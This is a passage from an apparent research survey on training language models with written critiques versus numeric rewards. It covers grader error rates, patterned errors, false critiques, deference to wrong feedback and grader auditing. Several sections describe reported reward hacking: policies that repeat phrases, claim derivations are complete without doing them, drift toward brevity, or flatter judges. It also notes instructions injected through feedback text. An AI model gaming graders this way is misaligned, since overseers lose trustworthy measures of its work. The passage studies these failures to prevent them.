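Now suppose a script turns the same verdicts into the words "correct" and "incorrect", and we train a feedback-conditional policy on them. Out of 100 responses, 30 are correct, and the script labels 24 of these "correct". It also puts that label on 7 of the 70 wrong responses. A perfectly trained policy prompted with "correct" reproduces the mix of responses that got that label, so at best 24 out of 31, or 77%, of its responses are correct.

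In the second round, the policy writes new responses with "correct" in its prompt, the grader labels them, and the policy trains on the new labels. The calculation is easiest with odds, the ratio of correct to wrong responses. Each round multiplies the odds by

(1 − *b*) / *a* = 0.8 / 0.1 = 8

The odds that a response is correct go from 30:70, or 0.43, to 3.4 after the first round and 27.4 after the second, when 96% of responses are correct. A third round would bring the share to 99.5%. These figures hold if each round trains only on new responses. If the second round mixes equal numbers of old and new ones, the share after that round is about 90% instead of 96%.

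The odds grow whenever 1 − *b* is larger than *a*, that is, when *J* is positive. With repeated training, random verdict errors in both forms therefore slow the policy's learning but don't send it in the wrong direction.

Verbal and numeric feedback can still differ after a single round, because verbal feedback depends on the ratio of the rates and numeric feedback depends on their difference. The table applies this calculation to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected, starting from 30% correct. It assumes that errors are random, although real errors rarely are.

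| Grader | *a* | *b* | *J* | Correct after one round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10% | 20% | 0.70 | 77% | 96% |
| Rule on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| AI judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 52% | 73% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 93% | 99.7% |

The reward model and the AI judge have similar values of *J*, but asking for "correct" works far better with the reward model. The reward model rejects many good responses, but its approval is strong evidence that a response is good.

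Self-distillation gives a similar result. Suppose "correct" changes a response's log-probability by *u* on average and "incorrect" changes it by *v*. A correct response gets (1 − *b*)*u* + *bv* on average, and a wrong one gets *au* + (1 − *a*)*v*. The difference is

(1 − *a* − *b*) · (*u* − *v*)

which is again the clean difference multiplied by *J*. This assumes that the model reacts to a false verdict as strongly as to a true one. A capable model might partly ignore a false verdict, which would help.

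*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* tested this case with a training method called RICOL. An agent in a grid world has to walk to an object named in its instructions. For each action, a template told the policy which action it had chosen and whether it would now "maintain" or "change" it. The researchers flipped this verdict at random in a growing share of cases. Training remained effective when only 70% of the verdicts were right (chance would be 50%).

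The researchers credit a *trust region*, a limit on how far each update can move the policy. It may well have helped, but the formula predicts some learning even without one, since *J* is 0.4 when 30% of verdicts are wrong in each direction.

### Errors with a pattern

Random errors in grading individual responses tend to cancel out across responses. An error tied to some feature of a response recurs whenever that feature appears, and training then favors the feature.

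Consider a judge with the same overall rates as before, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, that favors length. It accepts every long response, rejects every short wrong one, and accepts three quarters of the short correct ones. The table shows what happens when a feedback-conditional policy repeatedly asks for "correct":

| Response | Share at the start | Judge writes "correct" | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
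|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 24% | 75% | 58% | 51% | 44% | 0% |
| Correct, long | 6% | 100% | 19% | 23% | 26% | 46% |
| Wrong, short | 63% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong, long | 7% | 100% | 23% | 26% | 30% | 54% |
| All correct responses | 30% | | 77% | 74% | 70% | 46% |

The first round looks the same as the one with random errors. After that, accuracy falls, because a long wrong response is less likely to be marked wrong than a short correct one. Numeric rewards don't prevent this, since they average 1 for any long response and 0.75 for a short correct one. A policy can also learn to seek out such errors, but here simple reweighting is enough to lower accuracy.

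Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and patterned grader errors in training with numeric rewards. They used addition and subtraction of decimal numbers so that they could check every answer exactly and insert errors of their choice. Patterned false negatives did surprisingly little harm. When the grader rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting formulas, the policy dropped the format and then caught up with a policy trained without grader errors. When the grader rejected everything written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

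False positives that followed a pattern did lasting damage. A grader that also accepted answers close to the right one kept the policy from becoming exact. Egashira and colleagues then made the grader accept near misses only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. This grader made strictly fewer mistakes, but the results were worse, apparently because it pushed the policy toward overestimates or underestimates. The overall error rate therefore predicted the damage poorly.

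Wrong answer keys can produce a similar pattern. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that experiments with random flips don't resemble real training, where a fixed rule gives the same verdict every time. They replaced correct answers in the key with a model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered scores across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

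Verbal feedback can do more harm than numeric rewards when a checker rejects every correct response to a question, for example because it can't match "0.5" with "1/2". All the rewards are then 0, and GRPO makes no update. But Critique-GRPO asks for revisions in this case, and SDPO uses the error message, so a model that gave eight correct responses gets feedback that each one is wrong. Such cases may be frequent, because Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule's failures on eight responses to the same question. Some of that correlation may reflect the question's difficulty.

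### Wrong explanations

If a judge rejects the flawed median function and wrongly blames the sorting step, its verdict is still right and GRPO gets the correct reward, but a policy that reads the explanation gets bad advice. In the HelpSteer3 test described earlier, 26% to 44% of the judges' correct choices came with a flawed critique.

A wrong verdict has the opposite effect of a correct one, so a few wrong verdicts weaken the signal without changing its direction. False explanations don't cancel out this way, because an explanation can be wrong in many ways and its effect need not be the opposite of a true one's. If each false explanation described a different fault, the effects might spread over many parts of the code and mostly fade. But a judge that misinterprets something will probably repeat the same false claim.

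The implied advantages calculated earlier give an idea of how little it can take. After the true test result, the correct median function had an implied advantage of +0.92 and the version that never sorts had 0. After the false critique about sorting, they had −1.10 and +1.95. If a share *e* of the messages is false, the correct version's average lead is

0.92 · (1 − *e*) − 3.05 · *e*

This reaches zero when *e* is about 23%. With more false critiques than that, training favors the version that never sorts over the correct one, even if every verdict is right. Random verdict flips would have to reach 50% to have the same effect. The 23% figure depends on invented probabilities, so it isn't a general threshold. If false critiques moved the model less, they would have to be more common to do the same harm.

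Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model on step-by-step critiques of its own reasoning. It beat GRPO by 16.1 points and self-distillation from a reference solution by 5.3. The critiques changed the model's token probabilities mainly where the reasoning failed, and left the correct steps alone. This precision makes a critique useful, but a critique that blamed a correct step would presumably concentrate its effect on that step.

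*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) separates two parts of a critique: a quotation of the faulty passage and the reason it is wrong. The quotation directed the model to the passage, but the reason drove the correction. With both, a teacher with 8 billion parameters made the faulty passage less likely, by 0.79 on the paper's scale. With only the quotation, it made the passage slightly more likely, by 0.21. This suggests that a critique with the right quotation and the wrong reason would lead the model to change the right passage for the worse. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it removed reasons rather than falsifying them.

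### How readily models follow false feedback

A false critique does little harm if the model ignores it, but Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with critiques in their prompts may learn to follow them indiscriminately.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested how a model that answers questions about chemical reactions responds when every answer gets the same verdict, whether or not it is true. The researchers compared the results with those from a neutral request to review the answer. When told it was wrong, the model gave up 22–32% of its correct answers but fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. The loss in accuracy grew from 3.2–3.7 points at the first training stage to 8.7–9.2 at the third. Telling the model it was right improved accuracy by less than one point.

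These figures imply a break-even point. Suppose a share *w* of the answers that a grader calls wrong are in fact correct. Asking for a revision helps on average only if the answers it fixes outnumber the ones it spoils:

0.06 · (1 − *w*) > 0.22 · *w*

With the lower figure of 22%, *w* must be below 21%, and with 32% it must be below 16%.

Revision can become harmful overall even if the grader's error rates stay the same. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2 as before, when 30% of answers are correct, about 9% of the answers the grader calls wrong are actually right, so revision helps. When 80% are correct, that share is 47%, and revision does more harm than good. A method that imitated every revision would then train the policy to write worse answers. The numeric update doesn't reverse in this way, because *J* is 0.7 in both cases.

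The break-even point would be higher for a model that evaluates feedback more carefully, or for feedback that contains more than a verdict. The chemistry model also had no access to its earlier reasoning, which may have made it more easily influenced by feedback.

The wording of a claim affects how often a model defers to it. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions with a claim about what someone else had answered. On questions that a model answered correctly without such a claim, the models switched to a particular wrong option 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an expert, and 12.5% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a majority. A script that begins its feedback with "An expert reviewer found" may therefore make a model more likely to follow false messages. It probably does the same for true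 ones, so the wording should depend on how reliable the grader is.

Even accurate feedback can make a model more likely to repeat a mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on software tool calls that had returned an error. With the failed call and the error message in the prompt, all six became more likely to write exactly the same call again. When they always chose the most likely next token, they wrote it word for word on 19% of the tasks, up from 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the prompt, regardless of the message's content. On a code-repair task, however, the error message made models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program. A numeric reward can't cause this repetition because it never puts the failed text in the prompt. SDPO also avoids most of the problem by leaving the failed attempt out of the self-teacher's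 prompt.

### When flawed critiques still help

Given all this, Critique-GRPO's results look surprisingly good. Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step critiques led to solutions for 55.4% of the questions that a trained model had kept failing, although only 60% of the critiques were valid. The one-line verdict, which was always true, led to solutions for only 7%.

One reason is that the model had already failed these questions in every attempt. A false critique of a wrong answer mostly wastes a revision, while a valid critique may lead to a correct answer. The chemistry model, by contrast, lost accuracy because it also received false criticism of correct answers. Critique-GRPO reduces this risk by requesting revisions only when the grader has rejected every first attempt, but this doesn't help if the grader was wrong to reject them.

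Several revisions per question also help, because only one has to succeed. With step-by-step critiques, 36.5% of revisions were valid. If each of four revisions had succeeded independently at that rate, the model would have solved about 84% of the questions. It solved 55.4%, which suggests that the successes, and perhaps the valid critiques, cluster on certain questions.

Critique-GRPO scores the revisions before it trains on them. SDPO doesn't, and Hübotter and colleagues list its dependence on feedback quality as a limitation, because a model may not be able to learn from uninformative or misleading feedback. They also note that GRPO's advantages are unbiased estimates for maximizing the expected reward, while SDPO's are biased because they come from the model's reading of the feedback. The grader's errors can still affect GRPO, since it maximizes the grader's reward, but the policy can't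 add errors by misreading feedback.

### A comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to feed the same grader mistakes to one policy as numbers and to another as words. The studies that Gupta and Joshi review mostly concern errors in rewards, and the experiments on false feedback mostly stop at the model's next answer, without training on it.

*UniSD* (2026), a study of self-distillation, offers the closest evidence. It corrupted 5–20% of the answers in a set of science questions. In self-distillation, a teacher read the corrupted answers in its prompt and the student learned from the teacher's predictions. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to write the corrupted answers itself. Accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points with the versions of self-distillation designed to handle unreliable information, and by 5.2 points with fine-tuning. So a wrong answer seems to do less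 damage when a model reads it than when it has to copy it. But neither method used a numeric reward, and the teacher read answers rather than critiques.

A direct comparison could use programming problems with test suites thorough enough to serve as the truth. For each response, the experimenters would decide at random whether the grader makes a mistake, and then pass the same mistake to four policies:

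- one trained with GRPO on the score
- one trained with SDPO on a template sentence
- one trained with SDPO on a critique
- one trained with RLTF-SD, where the critique leads to a revision and the score checks it

Each kind of mistake would need its own runs, with error rates from 0% to 50%. For random flips, the formulas above predict that the first two policies stop learning at the same error rate. For wrong explanations, the scores stay correct, so the GRPO policy serves as the control and any drop in the other policies' performance comes from the explanations. Comparing a judge that repeats one false claim with a judge that invents a new one each time would also test whether varied mistakes fade.

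A critique can't call a correct program wrong without naming a fault, so flipping a verdict also introduces an invented fault. Adding a run in which the critique says only "This program is incorrect" would separate the effect of the wrong verdict from the effect of the invented fault. All four policies should get the same problems and the same number of sampled responses, and the experimenters should measure each policy's first attempts with the clean tests.

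### Checking revisions with the score

Scoring each revision, as RLTF-SD and Critique-GRPO do, can stop a false critique from doing harm. Even a grader with a 10% false-positive rate would reward only one in ten bad revisions.

A score can catch a critique's mistakes only if it doesn't share them. In the version of Critique-GRPO that uses a judge, the reward comes from the last line of the judge's critique. A judge that wrongly marks sorting as an error may then approve a revision that follows its advice. Unit tests are a much better check on the judge than the judge itself, but they check only the behavior they cover, so a false explanation of why the code works would pass.

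*EchoDistill* (2026) trains an audio model on noisy recordings to match a teacher that receives clean ones, but uses the teacher's signal only when it passes a check based on the task's reward. The check excluded 97.79% of the teacher signals known to be wrong, and overall accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 61.5% for GRPO. On the examples the teacher got wrong, though, the model was slightly less accurate than with GRPO (42.1% against 43.3%), and it gave the teacher's wrong answer 34% of the time.

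### Limiting each step

A trust region limits the damage that one bad message can do. RICOL mixes the current policy π₀ with π′, the policy that has read the feedback:

π(*a* | *s*) ∝ π₀(*a* | *s*)^(1 − α) · π′(*a* | *s*)^α

Here *a* is an action, *s* is the situation, and a small α keeps the new policy close to the old one. In the earlier example, 10% of the functions never sorted the list, and the false critique raised that share to 70%. With α at 0.1, one update raises it only to 13%. If the next few messages are accurate, they can undo the change.

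If the judge repeats the same false critique and it has the same effect each time, ten updates still bring the share to 70%. A trust region gives random mistakes time to cancel out, but it only delays the effect of a consistent mistake. It also slows learning from accurate feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues used a related idea for SDPO, mixing the current self-teacher with the one from the start of training. The best accuracy during training was 50.6% with the mixed self-teacher and 36.1% with one that used only the current weights. The experiment tested stability with ordinary feedback and did not test resistance to false feedback.

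### Correcting and auditing the grader

When the error rates are known, a numeric reward can be repaired with arithmetic:

corrected reward = (observed reward − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.14. The corrected rewards then average exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. No similar formula exists for a written critique, because you can't subtract an average error from text.

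But this correction requires the errors to be random and their rates to be known, and Zhu and Kang doubt that either is true in real training. When the answer key contained wrong answers that the model itself had produced, a related correction failed even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a training run records is generally not enough to detect wrong responses that the grader accepts. They add audits, in which a more reliable source checks some of the responses, and use the results to correct the update. Egashira and colleagues similarly used a perfect grader for one step in ten. Where patterned errors had merely stopped the policy from improving, this was mostly enough to restore progress. Auditing critiques would take more work, because the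 auditor would have to check every claim in the text as well as the verdict.

### Letting the grader say it is unsure

A grader that must answer "correct" or "incorrect" has to guess in doubtful cases. Suppose the example grader's errors are concentrated in a fifth of the responses, where it accepts 40% of both the correct and the wrong ones, so its verdicts there contain no information about correctness. On the remaining four fifths, it accepts 2.5% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, which gives the same overall rates of 10% and 20%.

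If the grader writes "I can't tell" in the doubtful cases, a verdict of "correct" becomes much more reliable. One round of training then multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.025 = 36 instead of 8, so the share of correct responses under "correct" rises from 30% to 94% instead of 77%. A numeric method could get much the same benefit by leaving the doubtful responses out of the group.

Feedback of "I can't tell" should leave a self-distilling model's probabilities nearly unchanged. The model might instead treat any expression of doubt as criticism, but the calibration procedure from the last section can test for this. The grader must also recognize its doubtful cases. Its confidence words may be unreliable, so it would be safer to run it several times and write "I can't tell" when the verdicts disagree. This catches random errors but not a consistent bias, which gives the same wrong verdict every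 time.

Training can also give doubtful feedback less weight instead of discarding it. *UniSD* compares the teacher's predictions under several different prompts and gives more weight to those that agree. Without this weighting, accuracy on the science questions fell from 85.0% to 81.5%, the largest loss from removing any single part of the method. Gupta and Joshi describe a related result for models that treat their own most common answer as correct. A tool that checked the answers was right in only 25–39% of the cases it approved. Giving extra votes to the answers it approved improved on plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using its approval to discard answers made results worse.

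A grader's uncertainty is rarely spread evenly across problems. In one study, graders without an answer key rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A grader that abstained on hard problems would make fewer mistakes but also withhold feedback where the policy most needs it.

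## Whether training on words makes a grader harder to game

Training on numeric rewards can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises the grader's score without doing the task better. If a judge gives extra points for long comments, a policy may learn to add a page of explanation to a faulty median function. Some researchers think training on words makes this less likely. Luo and colleagues write that their feedback-conditional policy avoids reward hacking because it doesn't directly optimize for the judge's score. Ye and colleagues call reinforcement learning "reward-seeking" and their own coaching method "distribution-matching". They argue that a policy trained on scores exploits anything that goes with a high score, while a coached policy only moves toward what the model would write after reading the coach's notes.

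The argument is that pressure to raise a score causes hacking, so a policy that never maximizes a score should be less likely to exploit the grader's flaws. This assumes that training on words doesn't create a score of its own, and that the grader's flaws cause harm only through the score. But a judge that scores long answers too highly will probably overpraise them in words too. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a biased feedback model can still cause reward hacking, and that coaching doesn't fix this.

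### A score in disguise

The ideal feedback-conditional policy does maximize something: the log-probability of a phrase of praise *c*, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. Online bootstrapping makes the penalty weaker. Suppose each round trains perfectly on new responses and always asks for the same phrase. After *n* rounds, the policy is

π*ₙ*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*)*ⁿ*

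which is the policy that maximizes

average of log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) − (1/*n*) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

After ten rounds, the penalty has a tenth of its original weight. If the judge praises 80% of plain functions and 90% of equally good ones with long comments, one round favors the long comments by a factor of 1.125, and ten rounds by a factor of 3.2.

Self-distillation also has a hidden objective. When the teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model with the feedback in its prompt, the loss that Ye and colleagues use can be split in two:

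KL(π ‖ teacher) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − average implied advantage

Minimizing the left side therefore maximizes the implied advantage, with a penalty for moving away from π₀. The penalty stays at full weight throughout training, and the loss can't fall any further once the policy matches the teacher. This seems the best reason to expect less hacking from coaching. But the protection comes from the fixed target, and a numeric method can have a similar target if its penalty for drifting is large enough.

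The protection weakens when the teacher changes. Ye and colleagues replaced the teacher with the latest policy after each pass through the data. The score on held-out user requests rose from 80.0 to 80.7, but accuracy on IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, fell from 83.1% to 74.9%. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), even a slowly updated teacher led to shorter responses and worse performance than a fixed one. The paper attributes this to a loop in which a confident student becomes the next teacher and trains an even more confident one.

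A policy can even game a fixed teacher. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small student models to match a larger teacher's predictions on the students' own responses, with no reward. The share of responses stuck in repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Once a phrase has appeared often enough, the teacher also predicts that it will continue, so the two models agree almost perfectly on a useless response. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between them by a factor of 63. The teacher had no feedback in its prompt, but self-distillation on feedback also compares predictions on text that the student wrote.

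Matching a better-informed teacher doesn't always improve the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that common self-distillation objectives don't in general guarantee that each update raises the expected reward, even under idealized conditions.

### Lower scores, equal accuracy

The most direct evidence for the claim comes from Luo and colleagues, who recorded the scores that GPT-5-nano gave to responses during training. The feedback-conditional policy and GRPO both showed a sharp initial rise in scores and reached their best accuracy in mathematics within 30 steps. After that, GRPO's scores were higher, but the two methods ended with nearly the same accuracy, so Luo and colleagues conclude that the feedback-conditional policy avoided reward hacking.

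The extra score could be inflation, or GRPO may have improved in rigor, completeness or clarity, which the judge also considers but a test of final answers doesn't measure. If GRPO was gaming the judge, this did no visible harm to its accuracy.

Ye and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence. After training Qwen3-8B, they tested it again on 1,000 of the prompts it had trained on. On these, training on scores produced a larger gain than coaching. On new prompts, coaching gained more:

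| Test | Gain from scores | Gain from coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out user requests | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| AlpacaEval | +2.8 | +5.5 |
| WildBench | +0.8 | +4.2 |

They found a similar pattern with GPT-4o as the feedback model, and they interpret it as reward hacking on the training prompts. Overfitting is another possible explanation, since training went through the same 7,500 prompts three times. An overfit policy should lose its advantage on new prompts, while one that has learned to exploit the judge should keep it.

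GPT-4o graded the held-out tests, so they also can't rule out flattery. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a policy trained on a judge's verdicts raised its pass rate on grade-school mathematics from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its true accuracy stayed near 20%. Judges from two other model families, not used in training, also accepted a larger share of its wrong answers, rising from 48% to 57% for one and from 76% to 92% for the other. A new judge can therefore make the same mistakes as the old one, so a fair test needs human graders or reliable answer checks.

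Comparing the two feedback models used by Ye and colleagues is one way to look for flattery. A policy that has learned to flatter its judge should have an advantage when GPT-4o both trains and tests it. In this case, the coach's lead on held-out requests shrank for Qwen3-8B but grew for OLMo-3-7B, so the results are inconclusive.

### Shorter and shorter answers

The clearest evidence against the claim that training on words makes a grader harder to game comes from Luo and colleagues, whose model's answers kept getting shorter when the phrase pool included praise for brevity. When asked for a concise solution, the model writes a shorter one, the judge labels it concise, and the update ties short solutions more closely to that praise before the next round.

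Suppose 20% of solutions are short at the start, and the judge labels as concise 90% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones. Each round triples the odds of a short solution, so their share rises from 20% to 43%, then 69%, then 87%.

This is reward hacking, even though the update uses no numeric reward. The policy gets better at earning praise through a feature the researchers didn't care about. The judge doesn't have to make a mistake for this to happen, because the short solutions are concise. The phrase pool works like a numeric reward with a bonus for brevity, and repeated training increases the bonus's effect.

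Luo and colleagues show that responses got shorter and training was unstable, but they do not show that accuracy fell. The harm to the model's mathematics is therefore an inference, but a plausible one, because responses grew steadily longer after they removed the phrases about length, as responses usually do when GRPO improves a model's reasoning.

Praise for brevity may not be the only cause of shorter responses. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) found that response length dropped suddenly with several distillation methods, at about the time their gradients became unstable. Instability can apparently shorten responses by itself. But since removing the phrases reversed the trend in Luo and colleagues' experiment, they must have caused much of the shortening there.

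### Comparing policies at equal distance

Weak training produces little hacking, whatever the method. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) followed a policy that learned from rubric scores on medical questions. At first, the training judge's score rose together with a separate "gold" score, which stood for true quality. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell, while the judge's score climbed to 72%. Comparing the policy at steps 240 and 600 would show much less hacking at step 240, although the training method was the same.

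A verbal method might look safer for the same reason, simply because it has moved the policy less. To rule this out, researchers can compare policies at the same distance from the starting model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, estimated by averaging

log π(*y* | *x*) − log π₀(*y* | *x*)

over responses that the trained policy writes. For a feedback-conditional policy, π should have the phrase of praise in its prompt, because that is how people would use it. The numbers in this example are invented:

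| Policy | Distance from start | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on words, final | 15 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Trained on scores, final | 40 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Trained on scores, earlier checkpoint | 15 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The two final policies suggest that words prevent hacking. The earlier checkpoint shows that stopping sooner would have worked just as well.

Distance is an imperfect measure, because a policy can move far from the starting model through a harmless change of format. It makes sense to also compare policies at equal true quality and see which has the more inflated score. Luo and colleagues' result comes close to this test, since GRPO had the higher judge score at almost equal accuracy. But the judge scored training responses, while the accuracy came from separate benchmarks.

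No published study appears to have compared verbal and numeric feedback at equal distance. The closest is *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of preparing models for reinforcement learning. In both, a larger teacher model had the rubric in its prompt and the student did not. One group of students imitated the teacher's complete answers, while the other wrote their own answers and learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on them. Both groups then trained on scores from the same judge.

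After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, the results looked similar until the judge graded more strictly:

| Preparation | Judge's score | Answers that claim to be good | Score without credit for such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 0.830 | 75.2% | 0.404 |
| Matching token probabilities | 0.894 | 1.7% | 0.889 |

The first policy had learned to describe an answer instead of giving one. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was complete and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric. The judge gave this a perfect score. The other policy wrote part of an actual derivation and scored 0.648.

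Policies with similar judge scores can therefore differ greatly in quality, and the way a model learns from text affects how it behaves under later numeric training. But the experiment doesn't show that training on words is safer than training on numbers, because both policies learned from a teacher that read the rubric and both finished with numeric rewards. The text the teacher read was also just a rubric, not feedback on an answer.

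Wang and colleagues also ran a comparison closer to the question, testing the distilled students, before any reinforcement learning, against models trained only on rubric scores. The training judge rated the score-trained models higher on all three benchmarks. A stricter judge, which had to quote evidence from each answer, rated the distilled students higher on the science questions, by 0.642 to 0.620 for the smaller model and 0.705 to 0.651 for the larger one. Part of the score-trained models' lead on those questions may therefore have been inflation. On the health and research questions, the score-trained models still led under the stricter judge, though by only 0.001 in one case.

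### Pleasing a critic that writes

A model can learn to raise a critic's scores without any change to its weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 played both author and judge. The judge commented on and scored a college application essay, the author revised it, and they repeated this five times. Paid readers rated the same drafts using the same rubric. The judge's ratings rose well above the readers', which fell in the last round.

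A second copy of the judge, which saw one draft at a time, stayed close to the human ratings. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was also no longer statistically significant when the author model and the judge had seen different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both models to misread the rubric in the same way. The problem was milder with GPT-4. As a simple precaution, anyone who trains on critiques could avoid showing the judge its earlier comments on the same answer.

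*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar case from legal work. An AI optimizer rewrote the prompt of a system that finds faults in contracts, and a judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer added a standard opening full of terms the judge favored. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding faults. Wahi also warns that an optimizer that accumulates objections to its earlier drafts can learn what satisfies the reviewer instead of what solves the task.

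The two cases show that written feedback doesn't prevent the problem, but they don't prove that written feedback alone would have caused it, since both systems also used scores or pass rates.

The critic can also be trained to maximize a score, instead of the policy. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) froze the model that solves the problems and used GRPO to train its coach, which earned a reward when its advice led to a correct answer. In a text game about crossing a frozen lake, this raised the success rate after advice from 23.4% to 65.4%. A deterministic program checked the answers, which leaves less to exploit than a judge would. If the reward came from a judge, the coach could learn to give advice on how to get high scores from that judge, and a policy trained on the advice would learn the hack without receiving a score itself.

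### Instructions inside feedback

Unlike a numeric score, written feedback can carry an instruction into the prompt of the model that reads it. A critique often quotes the response, and an error message may repeat text from a file, a web page or another program. If that text contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if it came from the grader. Tayal and colleagues point out that models in these systems are designed to act on feedback, so whoever controls the feedback can influence the policy.

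Numeric rewards can also be gamed, because text in a response can lead a judge to give a higher score. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, claims of quality that nobody had planted raised the judge's scores. But a score can only make the response more or less likely, while written feedback can introduce new content, and training may then make its effect permanent.

Tayal and colleagues call for ways to track where feedback came from and how far to trust it. Limiting feedback to a template or a fixed list of comments also helps, because it prevents sentences in the response from being passed on, but it also excludes details that make a critique useful. Checking revisions with unit tests also limits the damage, as long as the text can't influence the tests.

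### Reading the feedback

People can read verbal feedback before a model trains on it, which may be its most practical advantage. When answers began to shrink, Luo and colleagues could look through the phrase pool and remove the phrases about length. A reward model that favored short answers would have given them slightly higher scores, and someone would have had to run tests to find out why.

Developers can also catch a problem early by reading the feedback. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the policy writes a disclaimer for a mental wellness app. The coach sensibly recommends plain language and clear limits, but it also recommends closing with an offer to adapt the text, to show helpfulness beyond the request. A developer might suspect that such endings please judges more than users, and could delete that advice before training.

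The volume of notes makes them hard to review. With 7,500 prompts, eight responses to each and three passes through the data, Ye and colleagues' setup produces about 180,000 sets of notes. Reading them at a minute each would take 3,000 hours. A random sample of 300 sets has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a pattern that occurs in 1% of them, so sampling can catch common biases but will often miss rare ones.

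Notes may also become less informative to people. Chen and colleagues accurately describe their coach's advice as explicit and inspectable. But the coach's reward depends only on what the other model does with the advice, and training adapted the advice to that model. The reward doesn't require the words to keep their ordinary meaning.

Even a clear critique needs outside evidence to show that it is correct. Moya and colleagues showed that a checker's verdicts aren't enough to identify which of its approvals are wrong. The same applies to critiques if the judge has no information about correctness beyond the response itself, so an auditor has to add some. For example, to check a critique's claim that the median function handles an empty list, the auditor can run the function on one.
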